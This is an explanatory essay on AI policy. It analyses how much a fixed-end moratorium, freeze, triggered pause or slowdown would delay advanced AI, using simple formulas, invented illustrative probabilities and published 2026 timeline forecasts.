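# The expected value of delaying advanced AI, given how soon it would otherwise arrive

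## What is meant by delaying advanced AI, and why does its arrival date matter?

Delaying advanced AI means acting to make it arrive later than it otherwise would, usually to give people more time to make it safe. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The idea of a pause became widely known through an open letter in 2023, and more detailed plans followed in 2026. What any of these plans would achieve depends on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive, which nobody knows.

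Suppose that governments ban the building of advanced AI for ten years from today, while work on chips, algorithms and weaker systems continues. If companies would otherwise have built advanced AI in two years, they now have to wait until the ban ends, a delay of eight years. If advanced AI was twenty years away, the same ban would be just as hard to pass but would expire ten years before anyone could build it, and so wouldn't delay it at all.

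Scott Alexander comes close to this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay supporting a plan to slow AI down. He writes that if the world is only on track for a few modest AI innovations in the 2040s, then "none of this really matters one way or the other." This combines two conditions, that AI arrives late and that it is modest. Powerful AI that arrived late would still matter a great deal, but a ten-year ban passed today would not delay it.

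### The milestone and its date

Forecasters have many names for such milestones. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, the nearest equivalent is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) prefers a threshold defined by effects. His "transformative AI" is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

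None of these milestones has a precise boundary. Ord compares the approach to human-level AI with a hike up a mountain into cloud: the hikers cannot say on which step they entered it, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. Confusing one milestone with another does more harm than vagueness. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, AI that fully automates software engineering would arrive a year and a half before top-expert-dominating AI. If the automated engineer is one year away, the stronger system is two and a half years away. A two-year ban on building the stronger system would then not delay it at all, but someone who had confused the two dates would expect a delay of one year.

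The date that matters for a pause is the no-pause arrival date, which is when advanced AI would arrive, in years from now, if nobody acted to delay it. Published forecasts do not always give this date. The AI Futures Project admitted in 2026 that it had never made clear whether its forecasts did. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now forecasts what happens if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible."

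A forecaster who expects governments to step in may name a late date for that reason. Anyone who then cites that date to show that a pause would gain little is using an expected pause as an argument against pausing. The AI Futures Project's new convention avoids this mistake but may err slightly the other way, because the true no-pause date could be somewhat later than the fastest feasible one. A collapse in investment, for example, would slow AI without being a pause.

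The delay gained is the time between when advanced AI would have arrived without a pause and when it actually arrives. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI well beyond the human level) from 2030 to 2040, a gain of ten years. Both dates can be known because the scenario is fictional, but after a successful pause in the real world, nobody could observe when AI would have arrived without it.

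### Many possible dates

Because nobody knows when advanced AI would arrive without a pause, it makes sense to work with a probability distribution, which lists the possible dates and the chance of each, with the chances adding up to one. Ord argues that this distribution should be broad, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in their own narrow range, and many of the experts are themselves very unsure. He also warns against treating the uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date one prefers. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year should not carry on as though it will stay quiet just because the experts find that credible too. The warning applies equally to legislators who prefer the early dates and those who prefer the late ones.

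We can use a distribution to compute an expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a one-in-five chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $20.

Ord applies this to deciding whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if there were no risk of its coming too late. Unlike a long project such as this, a fixed-term ban is more valuable if AI would otherwise arrive early. A five-year ban on building transformative AI, with everything else continuing, would change the arrival date only if AI would otherwise have arrived within those five years, which has about a 1 in 5 chance on Ord's estimate.

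To make the reasoning easier to follow, suppose advanced AI arrives in 2 years with probability 0.3, in 6 years with probability 0.3 and in 15 years with probability 0.4. These numbers are invented and no forecaster holds them, but they include an early, a middle and a late scenario, which is all that most of the arguments about delay require.

Even in this small example, a single year is a poor summary of the distribution. The most likely arrival date is 15 years from now, yet there is a 0.6 chance that advanced AI arrives within 6 years. The average date is 8.4 years from now, but none of the three scenarios has advanced AI arriving then. A government that planned only for either date would ignore other possible arrival dates.

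### Three policies with one name

The ban in the opening case is a fixed-end moratorium. Nobody may build advanced AI before a set date, but preparation continues, and on that date companies may use everything they have learned. The ban therefore delays advanced AI until that date if it would otherwise have arrived sooner, and has no effect if it would have arrived later.

A freeze does much more because it stops all relevant progress for a number of years, in chips and algorithms as well as model training, and work then resumes where it stopped. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in two years, a ten-year freeze makes it arrive in twelve; if it would arrive in twenty, it arrives in thirty. The delay is ten years in both cases, so the sharp contrast between early and late arrival disappears. But a freeze is a far more intrusive policy, because it has to reach chip designers and academic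 researchers as well as a handful of large AI companies.

A triggered pause begins when AI reaches a stated level of capability or danger, rather than on a set date, so if advanced AI is far off, the pause starts later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models one version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready to deploy from any deliberate wait between that moment and its deployment. A year of waiting therefore delays the launch by a year, whether AGI took two years or twenty to become ready. Bostrom also thinks the wait may be easier to influence than the time before it, which depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment under fierce competition. The weak point of any triggered pause is the trigger, because somebody has to recognize the threshold in time and have the power to act on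 it.

The word "pause" fits only a freeze, because it suggests that AI development would later resume from where it stopped. Most proposals called pauses would stop less than a freeze would. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes the version they came closest to agreeing on. Governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, a leading model at the time, but would allow smaller ones. Alexander observes that such a ban might slow the improvement of algorithms a little but would not slow hardware at all. It would therefore be much closer to a moratorium than to a freeze.

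One objection from that debate repeats the ten-year example on a smaller scale. Most people said that companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before training their next big model anyway, so a six-month ban on starting training would gain no time. The objection doesn't apply to a six-month freeze, which would have stopped the preliminary work too, or to a six-month pause that begins when the next model is ready to train. Alexander calls a pause timed for the moment just before dangerous AI a "surgical pause". Others in the debate wanted a stop that would last until a regulator was in place, however long that took. So supporters and opponents of "a pause" often had different policies in mind. David Manheim, one of the participants, wrote afterwards that his biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were."

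The forum post *Deconfusing Pauses* goes further and proposes giving up the word "pause" because it covers both a lasting worldwide ban on AGI, meant as a permanent solution to the danger, and measures that slow AI to buy time. A lasting ban requires an agreement between the great powers and strict enforcement, perhaps backed by the threat of force, while slowing can begin with one country's safety rules. People who confuse the two may conclude that slowing AI is hopeless because they think it needs a world treaty, or that a permanent ban is easy because slowing looks easy.

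This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it concerns a policy's purpose and intended length, which don't determine how much time the policy gains. Two countries could each adopt a ten-year measure to gain time, and one could gain ten years while the other gained none, because the first stopped the preparatory work and the second let it continue.

### Years gained, and what a year is worth and costs

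Judging a pause requires knowing how long it would delay advanced AI, how much benefit each year of delay would bring, and how much would be lost by waiting. The probability distribution over arrival dates and the kind of pause determine the length of the delay. The benefits and losses are harder to estimate.

A year's delay would be valuable mainly because it could lower the chance that advanced AI ends in disaster when it arrives. The gravest danger is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. As Gan argues, extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how productive that research is, so existing estimates are guesses. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 50 percent if superintelligence had arrived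 that year, and assumed that each further year of research would lower it by about one percentage point. He called both figures very uncertain and hoped only to have the order of magnitude right.

The main downside of delaying advanced AI by a year is background risk, meaning the dangers that continue during the delay. Some of these harms are certain. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and that sufficiently advanced AI might prevent many such deaths. Background risk also includes unlikely events that would do vast harm, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Existing AI systems add to it too, because they keep running during a pause on building stronger ones and can do harm throughout.

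McAleese compares the two sides using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting may reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks accumulate in the meantime. By his estimates, they add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the amount that a year of research removes.

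This comparison seems to favor delay decisively, but the margin depends on which harms are counted. Other new technologies also bring step risks, above all engineered pandemics, and McAleese puts these at about 8 percent over the century. That averages less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, though the risk may not be spread evenly. The comparison also counts only existential catastrophes and leaves out the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. For a reader who thinks those deaths should count, a year of delay is much more harmful. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects the danger from AI to fall during a delay as safety work continues, while the danger from everything else rises. Once the two are equal, he thinks waiting any longer is a mistake. He guesses that reaching that point would take decades.

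The benefits and harms of a delay both depend on how many years it actually postpones advanced AI. If a moratorium expires before advanced AI would have arrived anyway, safety researchers get no extra time and no one waits longer for a cure. In the illustrative example, a ten-year moratorium causes no delay in the 15-year scenario, which has an invented probability of 0.4. Even then, the moratorium takes effort to negotiate and enforce, and Bostrom warns that people who have lived through a pause that came too early may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would have been useful.

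## How much delay does a pause buy if AI would have come early, late or never?

A short formula gives the delay gained from a fixed-end moratorium. Call the length of the ban L and the no-pause arrival date T, both in years from now. Advanced AI arrives at T or at L, whichever is later, so

delay gained = max(0, L − T)

where max means the larger of the two values. If T exceeds L, the subtraction gives a negative number and the zero replaces it. If advanced AI would never have arrived, T is infinite and a ban of any length gains nothing.

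The rule assumes that companies have everything ready, so that advanced AI appears on the day the ban ends. In practice it would take a little longer. If the final training run takes six months and nobody may start it under the ban, advanced AI arrives six months after the ban ends at the earliest. In the illustrative scenarios where advanced AI is 2, 6 and 15 years away, a ten-year ban then gains 8.5, 4.5 and 0 years, instead of 8, 4 and 0. The ban works as though it were half a year longer, which matters much more for a six-month ban than for a ten-year one.

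A freeze of length L moves the arrival of advanced AI from T to T + L, a delay of L, provided that advanced AI would otherwise have arrived eventually and the freeze begins before it does. For example, a ten-year freeze that began three years from now would gain no delay if companies needed only two years to build advanced AI.

A fixed-end moratorium therefore helps only if AI would otherwise have come before it ended, but a freeze can help even if AI would have come later.

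A policy can have the effect of a freeze without stopping chip production. In Gan's model of a single AI company, compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them) doubles every six months even while the company waits, so after a one-year wait it has four times as much. If the company then returns to building stronger models with one eighth of its compute, instead of the usual half, it has as much research compute at each stage as it would have had a year earlier without the pause, and it reaches every later milestone twelve months late. This works only if the limit on research stays in force after the pause has officially ended.

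For a triggered pause, T matters only through the time left when the pause begins. Suppose companies reach the trigger one year before they would reach advanced AI. A three-year ban that starts then and lets preparation continue delays advanced AI by two years, while a three-year freeze delays it by three. These delays are the same whether companies reach the trigger next year or in 2045. If the authorities have only a 70 percent chance of noticing in time, the expected delay from the ban falls from 2 years to 1.4. In Bostrom's version, the wait begins only once AGI is ready to deploy, so no preparatory work remains and a ban and a freeze of the same length produce the same delay.

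### When a pause stops only part of the work

Most measures would stop only some of the work that leads to advanced AI. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Companies may also recover lost ground once a temporary slowdown ends. A comment on Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, from the 2023 debate, describes how progress might gradually and partially catch up with its earlier trend.

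The carry-over share, c, covers both effects. It is the progress people make during a pause or recover right after it, divided by the progress they would have made without the pause. If c is 0.5, a ten-year pause and the recovery right after it yield as much progress as five ordinary years.

The delay follows in two steps. Advanced AI requires T years' worth of ordinary progress, and by the end of the pause the world has made cL years' worth, which leaves T − cL still to do. If that number is positive, advanced AI arrives that many years after the pause ends, at L + T − cL, which is (1 − c)L later than it would have. If the number is zero or negative, the work is complete and only the ban is holding advanced AI back, so it arrives when the ban ends and the delay is L − T, as under a moratorium. A single formula combines the two cases:

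delay gained = max(L − T, (1 − c)L)

With c = 1, the second term is zero and the formula becomes the moratorium's. With c = 0, the second term is L, which is always larger than L − T, so the formula becomes the freeze's. The formula applies only if advanced AI would eventually arrive; otherwise, the delay is zero for any c.

The table applies the formula to a ten-year pause in the illustrative example. The bottom row gives the expected delay, the probability-weighted average of the gains.

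| No-pause arrival date | Probability (invented) | Years gained, c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 years | 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −2 |
| Expected delay | | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10 | 2.8 |

A ten-year pause can therefore delay AI by 3.6 years or by 10 under the same beliefs about when it would arrive, depending on the carry-over share. In the 2-year scenario, the share makes no difference unless it is very low, because the ban already holds AI back for eight years. It matters most in the 15-year scenario, where a moratorium gains no time and all of the delay comes from work the pause prevented.

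Beliefs about arrival also matter less as c falls. Suppose a second person assigns the same three dates probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which are also invented. The expected delay from the ten-year pause then drops from 3.6 years to 1.6 at c = 1, but only from 5.9 to 5.3 at c = 0.5, and it stays at 10 at c = 0. People who disagree about when AI will arrive can therefore agree much more easily about the value of a near-freeze than about the value of a moratorium.

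A single number for c is a simplification, because the share can depend on how far away the milestone is. Suppose a company pauses for twelve months and then goes back to its usual research share with more compute. By Gan's formula, the next advance comes twelve months late, but the last milestone, which would have come after eighteen months, comes only about five months late, because the company catches up a little more with every stage. A carry-over share should therefore refer to the delay in advanced AI itself, not the delay in the first model released after the pause.

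### Slowing down without a ban

The formula also assumes that nobody builds advanced AI during the pause. Unlike a pause, a slowdown without a ban delays AI more the later it would otherwise have come. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple model of such a slowdown. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too.

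If this holds all the way to advanced AI, permanently halving compute growth doubles the remaining wait. In the illustrative example, advanced AI then arrives in 4, 12 or 30 years instead of 2, 6 or 15. The delay is shortest where AI was closest, because a slowdown adds delay gradually. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that extra compute hardly matters. If that happened, slower compute growth would delay advanced AI less.

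A ten-year period at half speed, with no ban, would gain 2, 5 and 5 years in the three scenarios. The average is 4.1 years on the illustrative probabilities, compared with 5.9 for the ten-year pause with c = 0.5. The entire difference comes from the 2-year scenario, in which companies working at half speed would finish in year four, but a ban would make them wait until year ten.

### How a pause could bring AI forward

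The last column of the table shows a pause that backfires. If c is above 1, the world is further along when the pause ends than it would have been without the pause, and advanced AI that was fifteen years away arrives in thirteen. The pause still gains time in the early scenarios, because the ban holds until year ten regardless of how much work people do before then. It loses time only in scenarios where AI would have arrived after the pause ended.

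Stored-up chips and ideas alone can't make AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. If hardware and algorithms advance at their old pace during a ban, companies can use them all at once when it ends, but that only brings them back to where they would have been. Astral Codex Ten describes such a pause as replacing gradual progress with one giant jump. The jump may be dangerous, but the formula includes only the arrival date, which hasn't changed. AI would arrive earlier only if somebody put in extra effort. Belrose expects governments outside a pause to try to leap ahead by encouraging AI investment, and Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could intensify competition between states by drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance.

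With c = 1.2, the expected delay in the illustrative example is still positive, at 2.8 years, but on the second person's odds it is only 0.2 years. Somebody who thinks AI is probably far away and that a pause would provoke a race should therefore expect a ten-year ban to delay AI very little.

### What each extra year of a ban adds

The table averages over three dates, but a real forecast spreads its probability over many. The arrival distribution, F(t), gives the probability that advanced AI would arrive within t years without a pause. For a fixed-end moratorium there is a convenient way to use it. Go through the ban year by year and ask whether advanced AI would already have existed by then. If so, the ban has gained that year, and if not, the year has made no difference. The chance that year t counts is F(t), so adding up these chances over the length of the ban gives the average number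 of years gained:

expected delay = ∫₀ᴸ F(t) dt

The integral is the area under the arrival curve between now and the end of the ban. In the illustrative example, F is 0 for the first two years, 0.3 from year two to year six, and 0.6 from year six to year fifteen. A ten-year ban covers four years at 0.3 and four at 0.6, so the area is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 years, as in the table.

Extending a ban of L years by one more year therefore adds about F(L) years of expected delay. The early years of a ban add almost nothing unless advanced AI is imminent, and later years add progressively more. On the illustrative numbers, a two-year ban produces no expected delay, a five-year ban produces 0.9 years, a ten-year ban 3.6 and a fifteen-year ban 6.6. Tripling the ban from five years to fifteen thus multiplies the expected delay by more than seven. Each extra year can add at most one year of expected delay,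 or at most 0.8 years if there is, for example, a 20 percent chance that advanced AI would never arrive.

The three-date example has jumps in it, so it's worth checking the pattern on a smooth distribution. The simplest is a constant hazard, under which advanced AI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it has not arrived yet. If the median date (the one with even odds of AI arriving before or after it) is m years away, the hazard rate is h = ln 2 / m. The arrival distribution is F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht), and the integral comes to

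expected delay = L − (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

If the median arrival time is 5 years away, which means a chance of about 13 percent each year, a ten-year ban delays AI by an average of about 4.6 years. If the median is 20 years away, or about 3.4 percent a year, the average delay is about 1.5 years. Quadrupling the median cuts the expected delay to about a third. Some delay remains because AI might still have arrived during the ten years of the ban.

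Short bans gain very little on this distribution. With the median at 5 years, a one-year ban gains about 24 days on average, and a six-month ban, the length requested in the 2023 open letter, gains about six days. A six-month freeze gains the full six months. Doubling the length of a short ban roughly quadruples its gain, because the longer ban covers more time and extends to dates by which AI is more likely to have arrived.

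### Why the median date gives the wrong answer

Treating a forecaster's median date as T avoids the integral, but it can give a delay of zero when the correct figure is positive. In the illustrative example, the median (the first date by which the cumulative chance passes one half) is 6 years. For a ten-year ban, this shortcut gives a delay of 4 years, close to the correct 3.6. For a five-year ban, it gives zero instead of 0.9. On the second person's odds, where the median is 15 years, it gives zero for a ten-year ban instead of 1.6.

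Other single dates do no better. In the illustrative example, using the average arrival date, 8.4 years away, would imply that a ten-year ban delays AI by 1.6 years, less than half the right figure, and using the most likely date, 15 years away, would imply no delay.

These errors come from the zero in the moratorium's formula. If advanced AI would have arrived before the ban ends, each year earlier means one more year gained, but any arrival date after the ban ends gives a gain of zero. Suppose the latest scenario in the example moves from 15 years to 50. The ban still gains 3.6 years, since the 0.6 chance of an early arrival hasn't changed. But the average date rises from 8.4 years to 22.4, so someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that a ten-year ban had become useless.

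Calculating the delay from the average arrival date lets late scenarios cancel out early ones. In reality they can't, because a ban never produces a negative delay unless c is above 1. The average date can therefore understate the expected delay from a moratorium but not overstate it, by Jensen's inequality. The median date can err in either direction. For a freeze, either date gives the right delay, since the delay is the same for every arrival date.

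Real forecasts are lopsided enough for this to matter. Ord's *Broad Timelines* discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of such AI by then, and a 10 percent chance that it is more than 25 years away. A planner who assumed such AI would arrive in 2028 would greatly overestimate the delay from a ban that ended soon after that year.

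### Pauses with no fixed length

All of these figures assume that L is known, but real pauses rarely have a reliable end date. A government may promise ten years and repeal the law after two, or pass a temporary measure that nobody ever lifts. David Manheim entered the 2023 debate seeing no reason to expect a simple pause for a fixed period, but Astral Codex Ten reports that another participant, Matthew Barnett, persuaded him it was more plausible than he had thought. Barnett worried that the length of a pause would be hard to control, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering.

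The uncertain end date of a ban is a fair objection to any single figure for the delay, but the method can account for it. Let F(t) be the chance that advanced AI would have arrived within t years without the ban, and S(t) the chance that the ban is still in force after t years. A year counts as gained only if advanced AI would already have existed and the ban still holds. If these two events are independent, the expected delay is the integral of F(t) × S(t) over all future years.

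Uncertainty about when a ban will end can make it more valuable. In the illustrative example, a ban with even chances of lasting 5 or 15 years gains 3.75 years on average, slightly more than the 3.6 years from a ban certain to last 10. A ban with even chances of collapsing at once or lasting 20 years gains 5.8 years on average. The later years of a ban gain more than the early ones, so the chance of a long ban more than makes up for the risk of a short one.

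The weak point in this answer is the assumption that a ban's length is independent of when advanced AI would have arrived. A ban is most likely to fail when companies are ready to build what it forbids, because until then it affects them little. Suppose that in the illustrative example, pressure to repeal the ban succeeds after five years in the 2-year and 6-year scenarios, but nobody minds the ban in the 15-year scenario and it lasts fifteen years. The ban then lasts nine years on average but adds only 0.9 years of expected delay, compared with 3.0 years for a ban that lasts nine years in every scenario. Anyone estimating how long a pause would last should therefore consider how long it would last if advanced AI were close.

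*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models one way a pause might end before its planned date. Two rival countries agree to stop, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that cheats could reach the paused frontier sooner. The trailing country would need twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. As this time shrinks, each country has less time to respond to cheating and must pay for more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's numerical example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

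These durations depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. They do show how much a small change in the end date can matter. In the illustrative example, a moratorium that started today and collapsed after 18.9 months would not delay AI at all, because the earliest scenario is two years away. One that lasted 31.8 months would delay AI by about 0.2 years on average.

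More efficient training could also weaken a ban over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the number of operations needed to train AI to a given level falls to about a third of the previous year's number each year. If that continued for ten years, reaching the same level would take roughly 1/59,000 as many operations, and inspectors who monitored only large data centers would miss training on smaller systems.

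Some pauses have no fixed length because they are meant to end when AI looks safe enough. Bostrom models a version in which developers test an AGI system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The more dangerous the system is, the more tests it tends to fail and the later it launches. A fixed delay can't adjust to the danger in this way, so an open end date can be an advantage if decision-makers act on the test results. The expected delay is the average of how long the tests would hold up the launch at each possible level of danger, weighted by how likely each level is.

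A pause that might never end is harder to handle. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but thinks "not today" each time. The people in charge of a pause could keep postponing the launch for similar reasons. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

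Any chance of a permanent pause makes the expected delay infinite, and cutting off the calculation at some date does not really solve the problem. Suppose the illustrative ten-year moratorium has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, and count only the next hundred years. That chance alone adds about 4.6 years of expected delay, more than the 3.6 years of delay from a moratorium that ends on time. An estimate is more informative if it gives the chance of a permanent ban separately and averages only over the pauses that end.

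## What do current forecasts imply about the delay a pause would buy?

The latest forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In the spring, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a median date of 2050 in answer to a similar question. Anyone estimating how much time a ban would gain has to decide how much weight to give each forecast.

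### The case for 2027

In August, the AI Futures Project explained a simple version of its method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI once uplift reached about 20. For uplift to reach 20, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so companies would reach this point in the spring of 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives 2030.

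By November the group had moved to earlier dates for a harder milestone. All its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The main reason was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that by November at less than 4 percent. A surprise that large is a reason both to bring the dates forward and to trust the model less.

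Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more. In the model he uses, doubling research labor alone speeds up software progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both labor and compute doubles its pace. After counting the extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

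This objection weakens some of the November calculations more than others. One uses the AI-driven speedup in the group's full model, where automation keeps accelerating research, and gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Another extends the recent pace in a straight line and still puts that milestone by the end of 2027. If compute explains more of the speedup than METR thought, the first calculation loses much of its support, but the second still holds as long as companies can keep adding compute at the recent rate.

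### The case for later dates, or for no particular date

Toby Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines*, from earlier in 2026, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives sooner and a 1 in 10 chance that it takes longer.

Ord supports this breadth partly with three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions peaked early, had long tails and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of them would be reasonable. Someone who adopts only one must think the other two forecasters are unlikely to have the better view, but when two equally informed people disagree, the other person has the better view half the time.

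The argument depends on the experts being roughly equally well informed. METR's staff saw internal data that Ord's three forecasters did not have in 2023, and Ord wrote before METR's report. A forecaster who trusts METR therefore has reason to put more weight on early dates than Ord does. The report's redactions limit how much other forecasters should shift toward those dates.

The 2050 median comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Apart from the cost limit, that is an easier standard than top-expert-dominating AI, yet the panel expects it to be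 met much later. The gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore mostly reflects disagreement about AI rather than about how to define AGI.

The panel's record so far gives some reason to doubt its forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. However, errors over 18 months are limited evidence about forecasts of a date decades away. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

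Median forecasts have changed a lot before. Ord reproduces a chart from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. His dates had moved later in the years after 2023, while Erdil's, at the cautious end of the range, had moved earlier.

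### Turning forecasts into years of delay

The expected delay from a fixed-end moratorium is the area under the cumulative arrival distribution up to the day the ban ends. Forecasters publish only a few points on that curve. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to connect those points with straight lines, starting from zero.

Ord's figures give a 10 percent chance that advanced AI arrives within 3 years, about 20 percent within 5 and 50 percent within 12. If the chance rises linearly between these points, it averages 5 percent over the first three years, which contributes 0.15 years of expected delay. It averages 15 percent over the next two years and contributes another 0.30, so a five-year ban gains 0.45 years. By year ten the chance reaches about 41 percent, and the second five years add about 1.5 years, so a ten-year ban gains about 2 years.

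Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord describes in detail, includes probabilities for more dates. It gives top-expert-dominating AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 1 year of the start of 2026, 28 percent within 3 years, 50 percent within 4.5, 63 percent within 7 and 76 percent within 11. The 50 percent point is his median year, 2030, and the points on either side of it come from Ord's figures for each American presidential term.

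The November forecast gives only one point, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arrival before 2028, which is one year into a ban starting in January 2027. The lower figure in each range below assumes that, without a ban, AI that misses 2027 would not arrive until after the ban period, and the higher figure assumes that it would arrive as soon as 2028 begins. None of the forecasters published these delays, which are calculated here.

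| Forecast | Milestone | 2-year ban | 5-year ban | 10-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, at 65% before 2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.0–1.3 years | 2.9–4.3 years | 6.2–9.3 years |
| The same, at 35% before 2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 0.5–1.2 years | 1.6–4.2 years | 3.3–9.2 years |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 0.2 years | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
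| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 0.07 years | 0.45 years | 2.0 years |

The forecasts differ most on short bans. A two-year ban would delay advanced AI by less than a month under Ord's distribution and by at least six months under the November distribution. For a ten-year ban, Ord's figure is nearly half of Kokotajlo's. A legislator who doubts that AI is close therefore has little reason to support a two-year ban but may still see some use in a ten-year one.

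The November ranges are wide for long bans because a single point gives no information about later years. If the chance of arrival stayed at 35 percent each year until AI arrived, a ten-year ban would gain about 7.7 years. This estimate is probably too high, because if AI did not arrive in 2027, an unforeseen obstacle might be the reason.

Only the median of the panel's forecasts is available, and it is 24 years away. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a ten-year ban would delay arrival by an average of 1.3 years, a five-year ban by about four months and a two-year ban by about three weeks. These delays would be longer if the distribution were skewed, with an early peak.

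Someone unsure which forecast to trust can average the expected delays, weighting each by their confidence in that forecast. With equal weight on Ord's distribution and the 65 percent forecast, the expected gain from a five-year ban is at least 1.7 years. Most of that comes from the earlier forecast. Giving equal weight to a second forecast that puts AI far off can at most halve the expected delay, no matter how distant its date.

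### What the averages leave out

When a forecast is broad, few of the possible delays from a pause are close to the average. On Ord's figures, a ten-year ban delays transformative AI by 2.0 years on average, but there is a 59 percent chance that it causes no delay because it expires before transformative AI would have arrived anyway. In the other 41 percent of cases, the average delay is nearly five years.

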